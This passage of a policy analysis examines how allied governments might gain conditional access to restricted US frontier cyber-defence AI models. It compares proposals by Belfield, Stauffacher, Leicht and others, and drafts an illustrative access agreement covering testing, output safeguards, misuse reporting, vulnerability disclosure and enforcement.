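The terms of ENISA's access to Mythos do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether the agency may share what it finds. If ENISA uses Mythos to find a flaw in software that both Polish and Spanish hospitals use, it has to be able to warn both countries. Glasswing's early confidentiality terms show that permission to do so cannot be assumed.

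### The position in December

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have signed an agreement that gives an allied state trusted partner access to American models. The Pax Silica declaration of November covers technology supply chains. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had asked in September for American reviews to come before British ones. Britain regained its early access through lobbying, but received no published guarantee.

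Allies have instead gained access piece by piece, mostly through arrangements with developers. In November OpenAI said it was supplying models to NATO's communications agency for cyber defence, according to UA.News' *OpenAI gives NATO access to AI models for cyber defense*. NATO was using up to 300 billion tokens a month, so this was more than a trial. But the arrangement does not stop the US government from ordering OpenAI to end the service.

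The latest American step involves only companies. On 3 December officials met the six companies that signed the White House accord in September. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December to monitor the safety of their models, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. An ally could learn a good deal from those audits, but the announced terms do not entitle it to see them.

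On 1 December, several European ministers called for something broader, an international agreement on AI safety, as Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* reported. Hungary had already circulated a paper whose proposals include requiring independent evaluators inside companies that develop frontier models. Europe has very few such companies, so most of the duties would fall on American ones.

### Five proposals for an exchange

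Researchers have written more about the terms of access than the governments have made public. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes using advanced chips as a reward for good regulation. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" is a related plan for a coalition of states. *Sharing the AI Windfall* describes that plan and adds other trades the United States could offer. Stauffacher's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026), published by the ICT4Peace Foundation, calls for a global agreement. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* advises middle powers (countries with sizeable economies but no realistic chance of building frontier models) on how to buy such models.

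| Proposal | What the recipient owes | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Regulation of frontier AI that an international agency has certified | Permission to import advanced chips |
| "Chips for Peace" | Safety regulation at home and a promise not to spread dangerous capabilities | Benefits that offset the cost of regulating |
| Stauffacher | Binding rules on extreme risks from the most powerful systems | Open models, shared computing centres and money for development |
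| *Sharing the AI Windfall* | Steps against the spread of weaponised AI or, for a rival, a halt to some risky development | Monitored access to restricted models, money, military protection or a say in some decisions |
| Leicht | Mainly payment, under long-term agreements | A negotiated supply of AI for the government and private companies |

Belfield's certified regulation would grow in stages. A government would first require developers to give notice before any training run above a set amount of computing, currently 10²⁶ calculations, and would later require them to assess the risks. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and share the results of safety tests. The largest data centres would send usage reports to auditors. An agency modelled on the IAEA would check each country's system, and countries that fell short could not import the best chips.

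These duties would place little burden on most countries, because few have a company that could train a model of that size. The audits would matter more to countries such as Malaysia that host large data centres for foreigners. Belfield thinks chips are easier to control than nuclear goods, because many steps in their production involve only one to three companies, while each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between six and 59 manufacturers. The plan also assumes that the best models will keep needing huge amounts of computing. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would be much less attractive if developers found ways to train them with less, or across many small sites.

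Stauffacher bases the proposed AI agreement on bank regulation. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on common standards for the few banks whose failure could endanger the world's financial system, and kept control of the rest of their banking rules. The AI agreement would likewise cover only loss of control over the most advanced systems and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm, and each country would decide everything else for itself. It would apply to models trained with roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ calculations that also showed abilities well beyond those of earlier models.

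*Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power. A supplier shares benefits when it lets an ally use a model under supervision and can end the access at any time. It shares power when it gives the ally something that changes its strength relative to the supplier, such as unsupervised use of the supplier's best model. A country might regulate its data centres in return for benefits alone, but it would probably want a share of power before it gave up its own AI programme, because the supplier could otherwise break the deal and leave it with nothing.

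### Whether Washington can bind itself

An ally that changes its laws in return for access needs some assurance that the access will last. *Sharing the AI Windfall* treats credibility as a central difficulty and begins with a country's record of keeping its promises. The recent American record on AI is poor. The US government dropped the AI Diffusion rule within months, abolished its programme for vetted data centres, and kept the right to bring back controls on Anthropic's models.

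The US could make a stronger promise in a treaty, but two thirds of the Senate would have to approve it, and Congress could still override it domestically with a later law. The president can make some agreements more quickly alone, but the next president can usually withdraw from them just as quickly.

An agreement can still penalize a breach. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that both sides start with small, reversible steps and agree in advance on the consequences of a breach, for example by placing something valuable in escrow. The US could deposit $200 million with a neutral bank, which would pay the money to Japan if the US cut off Japanese users without the agreed notice. This would give Japan a claim, which Anthropic's foreign customers did not have in June, and force an official to explain the payment to Congress. However, the payment would not restore access to the model, and it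 would be a small sum for the US government.

Under Belfield's plan, an international agency, rather than Washington, would judge whether a country's regulation was good enough. The State Department made that judgment under the AUKUS exemption. But banning chip sales to uncertified countries would not guarantee sales to certified ones, just as a 123 agreement does not guarantee that a country will get a reactor.

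A coalition like the one proposed in "Chips for Peace" could give smaller members some protection if they control something the US needs. The Netherlands and Japan make equipment that chip factories depend on, so they could restrict its supply if the US broke a promise. A country such as Kenya would have no comparable response and would have to hope that the Netherlands and Japan acted on its behalf.

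Stauffacher's proposal avoids part of the problem by relying less on American goodwill. Development banks could pay for regional computing centres, and countries could adapt open models from Switzerland or China without US permission. But the binding rules would have little effect unless the US and China, home to most frontier developers, accepted them, and President Trump has already objected to "globalist" interference.

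Leicht mostly assumes that no promise will be fully reliable and tells buyers to prepare for three risks. A supplier may raise its prices, so buyers should be able to switch to another. It may run short of computing power and serve its own country first, so they should buy from data centres in several places. It may also cut them off altogether, so Leicht recommends secure domestic data centres for the most sensitive work and a weaker fallback model from a close ally, such as one from the French developer Mistral.

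Leicht calls a complete cut-off a "nuclear option" because it would ruin the supplier's reputation for years. The June order was a much smaller cut-off, and European officials still asked for more American AI afterwards, partly because they had no better alternative. The US government may therefore conclude that a short suspension does it little harm.

All these protections also depend on the US having something to lose if it breaks its commitments. *Sharing the AI Windfall* warns that a country far enough ahead in AI might one day be able to break almost any agreement with few consequences for itself. If other governments expect this, they may refuse even deals that would benefit them.

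### If a free model is nearly as good

An ally that can download a model of similar quality has little reason to stay in any of these arrangements. Leicht says open models are usually a generation behind the best closed ones, so an ally would be accepting duties in exchange for a model that is usually one generation better.

The value of access to a stronger model depends on the job. A ministry that uses AI to summarise letters would hardly notice a slightly weaker model, and it would be foolish to accept foreign inspectors in exchange for a better one. But suppose a national cyber agency scans the software that runs its power grid, and a restricted model finds 100 serious flaws while an open one finds only 80. Finding the other 20 would justify a good deal of paperwork, because an enemy with the stronger model could find them too. Leicht makes a similar argument about defence, where a small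 disadvantage may decide whether an attack succeeds.

An ally is most likely to keep accepting strict duties when it uses the models for cyber defence and similar work. It has much less reason to accept them for general office use, so a scheme that imposed the same duties on both would lose many of its users to free models.

*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the US could limit the danger by offering allies models one to three generations behind its best. If Leicht is right about open models, allies could often download something as good or better for free. The US would then need to offer something more, such as money, military protection or engineers to help run the model.

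Chips hold their value better, because a country still needs them to run a downloaded model for millions of people. This is the main strength of Belfield's plan and of "Chips for Peace". Excellent open models might even increase demand for chips. But a government that wanted to serve only a few thousand users could use older chips or rent a data centre, so it would have less reason to accept an audit.

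Stauffacher treats open models as part of the reward, such as Apertus, a Swiss model whose makers publish its weights, training data and methods. Open models give poorer countries lasting access, but nobody can withdraw that access from a country that breaks the rules. Compliance would have to rest on each country's own interest in avoiding a catastrophe. That interest may be enough for most countries, which are not trying to build dangerous systems, but it is weakest in the few that are. Users can also remove refusals from a model with open weights, so releasing one above Stauffacher's own danger threshold would be risky.

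Leicht doubts that open models will stay close to the frontier. Developers find it hard to earn money from models they give away, governments may worry more about misuse, and China could stop releasing its best models after other countries come to depend on them. These are good reasons not to make a whole economy depend on future free releases. They matter less to a country that wants a fallback, because it keeps the models it has already downloaded. Leicht also has a view to promote, having co-written a report on how the US could export more AI to its allies.

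### What dependent states object to

The most common complaint is that Washington can withdraw access after granting it. Bitter writes that the G7's other members see dependence on the US as a liability and are spending heavily to reduce it, through programmes such as the EU's InvestAI. This will take years, and it may only shift their dependence to American chips. Al Majalla points out that even large European computing centres will probably need chips from US companies such as Nvidia.

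Allies also dislike being ranked. Al Majalla describes a West in which one country gets broad access, another gets limited access and a third gets none. Some remedies would make this worse. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, said in November that Australia and the other Five Eyes countries, which share intelligence with the US, should get priority access (Head Topics, *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*). That would favour Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand over France, Germany, Italy and Japan.

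A trusted partner might also have to accept American limits on use without any say in them. At the December meeting Anne Le Hénanff, France's digital minister, rejected the idea that AI safety was the business of other parts of the world and not of Europe. *Sharing the AI Windfall* proposes a modest concession, letting allies add their own tests to those that American models must undergo. Germany, for instance, could add one on industrial control systems, and both countries would learn from the result. Giving allies a vote on whether to release a model would be a much larger concession, which the US is unlikely to make.

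Poorer countries have the strongest complaint, because they had hardly any part in discussions of AI governance. Stauffacher cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that belong to none of the main international initiatives on the subject. Stauffacher argues that these countries will not accept binding rules if those that already have the technology seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". Many developing countries feel this has already happened to them with nuclear technology under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Stauffacher wants the access to be funded and to start early.

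Access to a model would not by itself do much for countries that lack reliable electricity and internet connections. Roughly a third of the world's people are still offline, and models work poorly in many African and Asian languages. Trusted partner status will not help nurses in a rural clinic that has four hours of electricity a day. Stauffacher wants development banks to pay for electricity, connections, computing and training together. This would make the offer more useful, but far more expensive than letting an ally's cyber agency log in to an American server.

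### The case for American discretion

The American government has good reasons to keep some freedom to refuse access. Each new partner is another organisation that a spy could break into. A friendly government may also be voted out and replaced by a less friendly one, or turn out to have careless contractors. David Wroe of Good Ancestors, an Australian organisation, wants Australia to be among the first countries given access, but he told the same newspaper that he understands why American companies and officials are careful about access to such powerful tools.

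Fixed rules could also be too slow. If ENISA's login appeared for sale on a criminal forum on a Friday night, Anthropic should be able to block the account without waiting for a committee to meet on Monday. Publishing every detail of how officials assess an applicant's security could also help a hostile intelligence service prepare a front company that would pass.

These arguments support emergency powers and secrecy for a few checks, but they don't justify keeping applicants from finding out which office decides, what kind of evidence it requires or whether a refusal is final. The US gives arms buyers much more information than this, even though missiles are also dangerous.

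Allies are right to worry that officials could also use their discretion over access as leverage in unrelated disputes. Leicht notes that Washington has become more interested in using technology deals to win concessions in other areas of foreign policy. An official who can withhold a model for an unstated security reason can also withhold it during a tariff dispute, and the ally has no way to tell the real reason. Written criteria would make this harder, so some officials may prefer not to have them.

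## Writing the duties into an agreement

An ally needs written criteria for getting access, but it also needs to know what it will owe afterwards and what it can claim if the supplier fails. To see how an agreement could set this out, suppose a developer gives the national cyber agency of a mid-sized country two years' access to a hosted model that finds flaws in software. Forty named analysts get a version with fewer output safeguards than the public one, and the agency wants to share access with the company that runs the power grid. The terms and numbers in this example are invented unless they come from a named law, code or policy.

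### The agency's four duties

Each of the agency's duties has a trigger, a required action, a deadline, a form of proof and some exceptions. This structure is meant to avoid vague words such as "rapid", which appears in Anthropic's promise to the US government.

| | Shared testing | Output safeguards | Misuse reports | Repair of defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer gives the agency test access to a new model | Access begins | The agency has reason to suspect misuse or an attempt at it | Either side learns of a defect in the model, its output safeguards or the agency's software built on it |
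| Act owed | Run the agreed tests and share the results | Keep the agreed classifiers on for all but approved accounts | Tell the developer and a named authority | Whoever controls the faulty part repairs it |
| Deadline | 20 working days, or 24 hours for a dangerous finding | 4 hours to switch a classifier back on after noticing that it is off | First warning in 24 hours, details in 72, final report a month later | 24 hours, 7 days or 30 days, by severity |
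| Proof | A log of every test run | The developer's server logs | A time-stamped receipt | The other side repeats the test and the fault is gone |
| Exceptions | Details of secret national systems | Sealed test systems | Suspects' names during a police investigation | 14 more days if the repair would interrupt an essential service and a temporary block is in place |

Twenty working days may not leave much time for testing, since AISI's tests of Astra showed that a single run can take nearly two days. The clause also has to specify what happens after a bad result. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found many proposals under which test results would decide whether a developer may continue. They also caution that changing the wording of a prompt can change a score considerably, and that a model that answers biology questions well may still be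 unable to help an amateur make a weapon.

A bad result therefore triggers a procedure rather than an automatic ban. The developer has five working days to repair the problem, restrict the version it supplies, or explain in writing why it will do neither. The agency can then refuse the new model and keep access to the old one.

The duty to keep output safeguards on is the easiest to check, since the developer runs the model and can see whether a classifier is working. The weak point is the list of accounts approved for exemptions. Approvals expire after 30 days because otherwise an analyst who gets an exemption in March to study a piece of ransomware may still have it in October, when somebody steals her password.

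A misuse report requires only a reasonable suspicion. If an analyst's account starts sending requests from another country at three in the morning, the agency has to warn the developer within a day, though it may take weeks to learn who was responsible. The report can leave out names while the police investigate, but it has to describe the method, because the developer needs to know it to stop the next attempt.

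### Deadlines from European rules

The three steps for misuse reports come from the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of hardware and software products. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of a severe security incident affecting its product has had to send an early warning within 24 hours, stating whether it suspects a crime. Within 72 hours of learning of the incident, it must describe what happened and what users can do about it. The final report, with the likely cause, is due a month later. For a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, an online summary of the reporting rules.

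Splitting the report makes sense because on the first day the agency may know only that someone used a stolen login. If it had to explain the cause at once, it would have to guess or delay the report.

The manufacturer's time limit for reporting starts when it becomes aware of the problem. *CRA reporting obligations*, a guide by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, says a customer complaint or a press article can start it, and advises companies to decide who judges whether they are aware. In the invented agreement, the time limit starts when anyone with access to the model, including a contractor, has the information. Otherwise a warning could sit in a junior employee's inbox for a month without anyone breaking the agreement.

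The developer may have to report the same incident to the EU's AI Office. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets reporting deadlines for signatories that develop the most capable models. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

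| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It has more time to report a death than a cyberattack, probably because an attack may be spreading while the developer writes its report, and it can take longer to establish whether a model contributed to a death.

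The code also requires developers to give users and other companies a clear channel for reporting incidents, as the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes. But the code sets no deadline for users to report. Under the invented agreement, if someone uses the model to shut down part of the grid, the agency has one day to warn the developer, which then has two days to tell the AI Office. If the agency had a week, the Office might not find out for nine days, even if the developer followed the code.

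### Flaws in other people's software

The agency will also find flaws in software that neither side controls, such as a program that hospitals use to book scans. The Cyber Resilience Act allows anyone to report such a flaw but would not require the agency to do so. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), like Anthropic's, covers only the company's own findings, so neither would apply to flaws the agency finds. The agreement gives the agency five working days to tell the software's maker. The agency has to publish the flaw after 90 days, or earlier if a patch comes out.

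Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* describes a 2015 dispute that arose after Google kept strictly to the customary 90-day deadline and disclosed a flaw in Microsoft's software two days before Microsoft planned to release a patch. Extending the deadline by up to 14 days for a vendor that is close to releasing a patch would avoid this.

Someone also has to make sure that publication happens. Nearly three weeks after Anthropic launched its ledger of open-source findings, VulnCheck counted ten findings that Anthropic had not disclosed within the 90-day limit. VulnCheck also thought Anthropic's policy contradicted itself about when details would be published. Under the invented agreement, an outside coordinator publishes the flaw if the agency is a week late.

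A national cyber agency may have a reason for secrecy that a bank lacks, because its government's spies could use the flaw. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a country's cybersecurity team may delay passing a manufacturer's report to other countries in exceptional circumstances, but it must immediately tell ENISA, justify the delay and say when it will pass the report on. The example follows this model by letting the agency withhold a flaw's details once, for 30 days, if it tells the developer that it is withholding something. The agency may not use the flaw for an attack during that time.

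### What the developer owes in return

The developer promises 90 days' notice before it withdraws the model or makes it less useful for the agency's work. In an emergency it can suspend access at once, but it must give reasons within 24 hours. If the agency did nothing to cause the suspension, the developer supplies its next-best model the same day and refunds the difference in price. The weaker model will miss some flaws, but the agency can keep scanning.

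The developer also warns the agency about jailbreaks and other defects, on the same 24-hour and 72-hour schedule that the agency follows for misuse. European manufacturers have a similar duty to tell affected users about exploited flaws and severe incidents, and the authorities may warn users themselves if a manufacturer is too slow. The agency could likewise warn the grid company if the developer is too slow.

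The developer must keep the agency's reports confidential. It may use them to repair its systems, but it may not advertise with them or reveal that someone attacked the agency. This protects the agency's identity and the layout of its networks. Either side may still warn others who run the same faulty software, which avoids the trouble Glasswing's early terms caused.

These duties are reciprocal only if the developer loses something when it fails to meet its own. If the developer delivers a usable test version ten days late, the agency gets ten more days to submit its results. If the developer gives too little notice or fails to warn the agency about a defect, it owes the agency a month's fees.

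A party to a contract can often stop performing when the other side defaults. The agreement rules this out for misuse reports and output safeguards, because these duties protect hospitals and companies that never signed it. Those outsiders shouldn't lose their protection because the developer defaulted, for example by paying a refund late.

### Passing the duties on

When the agency shares access with the grid company, the duties have to go with it. The European Union dealt with a similar problem in 2021, when it issued standard contractual clauses for organisations that send personal data abroad. The parties may add terms but may not change or contradict the clauses, so a small firm doesn't have to negotiate with a large one about them. Several would suit access to AI:

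- A recipient may generally pass data to another company abroad only if that company accepts the same clauses or protects the data to a similar standard.
- A recipient that processes data for the sender and hires a subcontractor must put essentially the same duties into a written contract. It remains fully responsible for what the subcontractor does.
- If that recipient goes bankrupt, the sender can end the subcontractor's contract directly and have the data erased or returned.
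- A new party can join by signing an annex, if the existing parties agree. It owes nothing for the period before it joined.
- The people whose data is involved can enforce many of the clauses, although they never signed them.

In the example, the grid company signs the annex, so the developer can enforce the duties against it directly. If the grid company hires a security firm to run the scans and one of the firm's employees uses the model to attack a competitor, the grid company is responsible.

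Developers would probably resist giving outsiders a right to enforce the terms, because they cannot estimate how many claims they would face. This right would let a hospital that runs faulty software demand a warning, which nobody outside Glasswing could do. As a compromise, the agreement lets the hospital ask for an order to issue the warning, but not for damages.

The European clauses also let a sender audit a company that processes data on its behalf, at reasonable intervals or when there are signs of a breach. The sender may inspect the premises or appoint an independent auditor. A cyber agency is unlikely to let a foreign company's staff read its files. An auditor with a security clearance could read them and tell the developer only whether the agency had met its duties and, if not, which ones it broke. Once a year, the same auditor would check whether the developer had kept the agency's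 reports confidential and sent its own warnings on time.

### From a missed deadline to exit

Under the European clauses, a sender must suspend transfers to a recipient that breaks the rules. It may end the contract if the recipient has not put things right within a month. Suspending everything at once would be too harsh for an agency that uses the model to protect hospitals, so the invented agreement has four steps:

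1. The developer describes the breach in writing, and the agency has ten working days to correct it.
2. If the agency fails, the developer suspends the accounts or functions involved. It might stop the model from writing exploits but let it keep finding flaws.
3. If the breach continues for another month, the developer suspends all access for three months.
4. After a second full suspension, or a serious and deliberate breach, the developer may terminate the agreement.

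The developer can still block a stolen login immediately. But if it cuts off the whole agency in an emergency, it has to restore access after 72 hours unless an independent expert agrees that the danger continues.

When the two sides disagree about whether a breach happened or how severe a jailbreak is, three technical experts decide within ten working days. Each side picks one, and those two pick the third. Arbitrators settle claims for money, which can take longer.

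The agreement must also specify how much access the agency keeps while the experts deliberate. If it keeps full access, it gains from delay, but if it loses all access, the developer can use the delay to force a settlement. Under this agreement, the model keeps finding flaws but writes no exploits until the experts decide. Both sides have a reason to finish quickly, because the agency loses some of what it needs and the developer still has to serve a customer it distrusts.

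Either side may leave on six months' notice. The developer then deletes the agency's data and certifies the deletion, as the European clauses require of companies that process data for others. For two more years, the agency must report any misuse it discovers from its period of access, and the developer must keep the agency's reports confidential. Leaving is much simpler than under a nuclear agreement because the agency has no weights to return.

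### Contract, licence, memorandum or treaty

The same duties mean different things in different legal forms.

| Form | Who can enforce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private contract | Either party, through a court or arbitrators | It cannot stop a government from ordering the developer to cut access |
| Licence condition | The government that issued the licence | The recipient can rarely insist that the licence continue |
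| Non-binding memorandum | Nobody in court | Each side can only complain or stop cooperating |
| Treaty | The states that joined it | It reaches a developer only through national law |

A contract is the best form for duties that must be met within hours. But the agency belongs to a state, and states can often claim immunity from foreign courts, so the developer would want the agency to waive immunity for disputes under the contract. A memorandum is quicker to sign, and officials may prefer it for research with unpredictable results. But it gives weak protection against a change of policy, as Britain found when American developers stopped sharing some unreleased models with it.

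Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980) sets out how states may respond to a "material breach" of a treaty. A state commits one if it rejects the treaty without a legal ground or violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. If the treaty has only two parties, the injured state may invoke the breach to suspend or end all or part of it.

Suppose the United States promised an ally six months' notice before cutting off its access, and the ally agreed to admit American inspectors in return. If the United States then cut off access without notice, the ally would have a strong case for suspending the inspections. If the agreement also required misuse reports, a report that arrived two days late would probably not be a material breach.

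If one member breaches a treaty with many members, the others can suspend or end it by unanimous agreement. A member that the breach especially affects may seek to suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any other member may seek to suspend its own duties only if the breach radically changes everyone's position. That could happen if all the members had promised not to release a dangerous model and one of them released it.

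The procedure could take about two and a half years. A state has to announce what it plans to do and normally wait three months for objections. If another state objects and they cannot settle the dispute within a year, either can start conciliation. Appointing the five conciliators can take four months and their report another twelve, and the report only makes recommendations. The United States signed the convention in 1970 but has never ratified it, though it accepts many of the convention's rules as customary law.

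Article 60 lets a treaty set its own rules on breach. A treaty on AI access should do so by listing material breaches and setting a response time in days. It should also keep technical thresholds in an annex that officials can change without another ratification. Scholefield and colleagues review proposals that would start regulating models at thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ training calculations, and some researchers want to revise such figures every couple of months.

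A contract and a short agreement between the two governments would probably work best for the agency. The contract would set out the daily duties. In the agreement, the developer's government would promise to give notice and reasons before ordering a cut-off.

### When compliance pays

Clear clauses do not guarantee that the agency will follow them. Another simple illustration shows when it has a reason to comply. Suppose a duty costs the agency k a month, and access is worth V a month more than the best substitute. Each month that the agency is in breach, the developer detects it with probability p and, if it does, suspends the agency for T months. After the suspension, the agency resumes the breach.

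An agency that complies gains V − k every month. One that breaks the rule gains V a month for 1/p months on average, and then nothing for T months. Over the whole cycle it averages V/(1 + pT) a month. If it ignores the difference between money now and money later, compliance pays when

k ≤ pTV/(1 + pT)

Suppose access is worth 1 million a month to an agency, the chance of being caught breaking the rule is 20% each month, and a suspension lasts three months. An agency that breaks the rule has access for five months on average, then loses it for three. It gains 5 million in eight months, or 625,000 a month, so it is better off complying if the duty costs no more than 375,000 a month. If a good open model reduces the value of access to 300,000 a month, the limit falls to 112,500. Complying with a duty that costs 200,000 a month would then be worthwhile only if the developer lengthened the suspension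 to at least ten months.

The limit depends on the chance of detection multiplied by the length of suspension, so doubling either has the same effect. Better detection is usually preferable, because it doesn't lengthen the time the agency's defenders go without the model after a mistake.

V also changes over time, even if open models stay about a generation behind the best closed ones, as Leicht estimates. It falls when a strong open model comes out and may rise again when the developer releases its next closed model. A duty that was worth accepting when the agreement was signed may therefore stop being worth it within months.

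The test leaves out three important things:

- **Harm to others.** A late warning might cost the agency nothing and a hospital 10 million. The agency may find it cheaper to break a duty that is well worth its cost to society.
- **Gains from the breach itself.** Suppose the country's spies use the model for attacks, and this is worth 500,000 a month to the agency. The limit then falls from 375,000 to 62,500. If the attacks are worth more than 600,000, the agency would break the agreement even if compliance were free.
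- **The cost of suspending.** The developer loses fees and perhaps a government's goodwill. If it acts on only half the breaches it detects, p is in effect 0.1 and the limit is about 231,000.

### Reports that expose the reporter

With the same numbers, an agency under a strict agreement has a financial reason not to report its own breach. Suppose an analyst switched off a classifier for a month. If the agency reports this, it loses three months of access, worth 3 million. If it says nothing, it has a one in five chance of losing that access, an expected cost of 600,000.

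To encourage reporting, the code of practice states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to European privacy law, under which a company that reports a data breach does not automatically face a penalty, but expresses doubt about whether the principle will hold in practice. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the mere act of notifying does not increase a company's liability, but the facts in the notice still might. For example, a report that an employee ignored an alarm for a week could help an injured customer's claim against the company.

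If the agency promptly reports a mistake, the invented agreement lets the developer contain the danger, for example by blocking an account, but not suspend the agency as punishment. The agency loses this protection if it acted deliberately or reports the same mistake a third time. Neither side can use the other's reports against it in arbitration. But a contract cannot take away an outsider's right to sue, so only a law could fully protect the reporter. Such a law would also need limits, because a careless company should not avoid paying a victim by reporting its mistake quickly.

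### Privacy, trade secrets and rivals

A useful misuse report may contain the requests someone sent, which may include a patient's records or a company's code. The agreement therefore gives the developer the technique, the times and the affected functions, but sends names and personal data only to the authority that needs them. A party that removes confidential material must provide a meaningful summary and explain the removal as far as it can. The European clauses have a similar rule for people who ask to see the contract that covers their data.

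The code of practice calls for developers to keep records of serious incidents for at least five years, but a customer may want its requests deleted quickly. Under the agreement, the developer keeps incident records for five years and deletes routine requests after 30 days. The drawback is that if nobody notices a slow attack for two months, some of the evidence will already be gone.

A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's, so a developer that finds one will want to warn its rivals. Competition law forbids rivals to coordinate prices or divide up customers, and their lawyers may worry about any regular exchange of information. The US antitrust authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to be a problem. Sharing technical details is fairly safe, but agreeing on release dates or deciding together which customers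 to suspend would be much riskier.

Rival companies already work together on flaws in open-source software. On 25 June, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others launched Akrites, according to the 4 July issue of the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). It gives critical open-source projects a shared response team and a single disclosure process. Maintainers need this help because, at the rate they were patching, VulnCheck estimated they would take about 2.4 years to clear the backlog of Anthropic's findings.

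The hypothetical agreement allows the developer to send details of how a jailbreak works and how to fix it to a neutral body, which passes them to every affected company, including small ones. The exchange excludes prices, customers' names and launch plans, and each developer decides independently whether to suspend anyone.

### When a government orders a cut-off

The 20 June 2026 issue of *Policy Pulse* called the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the first government recall of a deployed frontier cyber model. A contract could not have prevented the suspension, because a court will not order a developer to break the law. But a contract can specify what the developer must do before and after it complies.

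The European clauses cover a similar conflict, in which a foreign government orders a company to hand over personal data. The company must notify whoever sent it the data, or try to get permission to do so if the law forbids it. It must check whether the order is lawful and challenge it if there are reasonable grounds to think it isn't. It must also ask a court to suspend the order during the challenge, and disclose no more than the order requires.

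The developer in the example accepts the same duties for an order to cut access. It tells the agency at once if the law allows it, cuts off only the accounts the order covers, and challenges an order that looks unlawful. Developers may resist the duty to challenge orders, since suing their own government is expensive and may lead to worse treatment. The agency could offer to share the legal costs.

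The agency can make a narrow cut-off easier by recording each analyst's nationality and employer in advance, information that Anthropic did not have in June. The developer can then block ten accounts and leave thirty open. This would not help if the order covered every foreign organisation, so the refund and the fallback model apply here too. If the order also covers the fallback, the agency will need a model on its own computers.

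The agency's own government might also interfere, for example by forbidding it to report a flaw that the country's spies want to keep secret. The agency therefore promises that it knows of no law that would stop it from reporting flaws, and that it will tell the developer if this changes. If the agency can no longer report flaws, the developer may suspend the functions that find new ones until the agency can report again.
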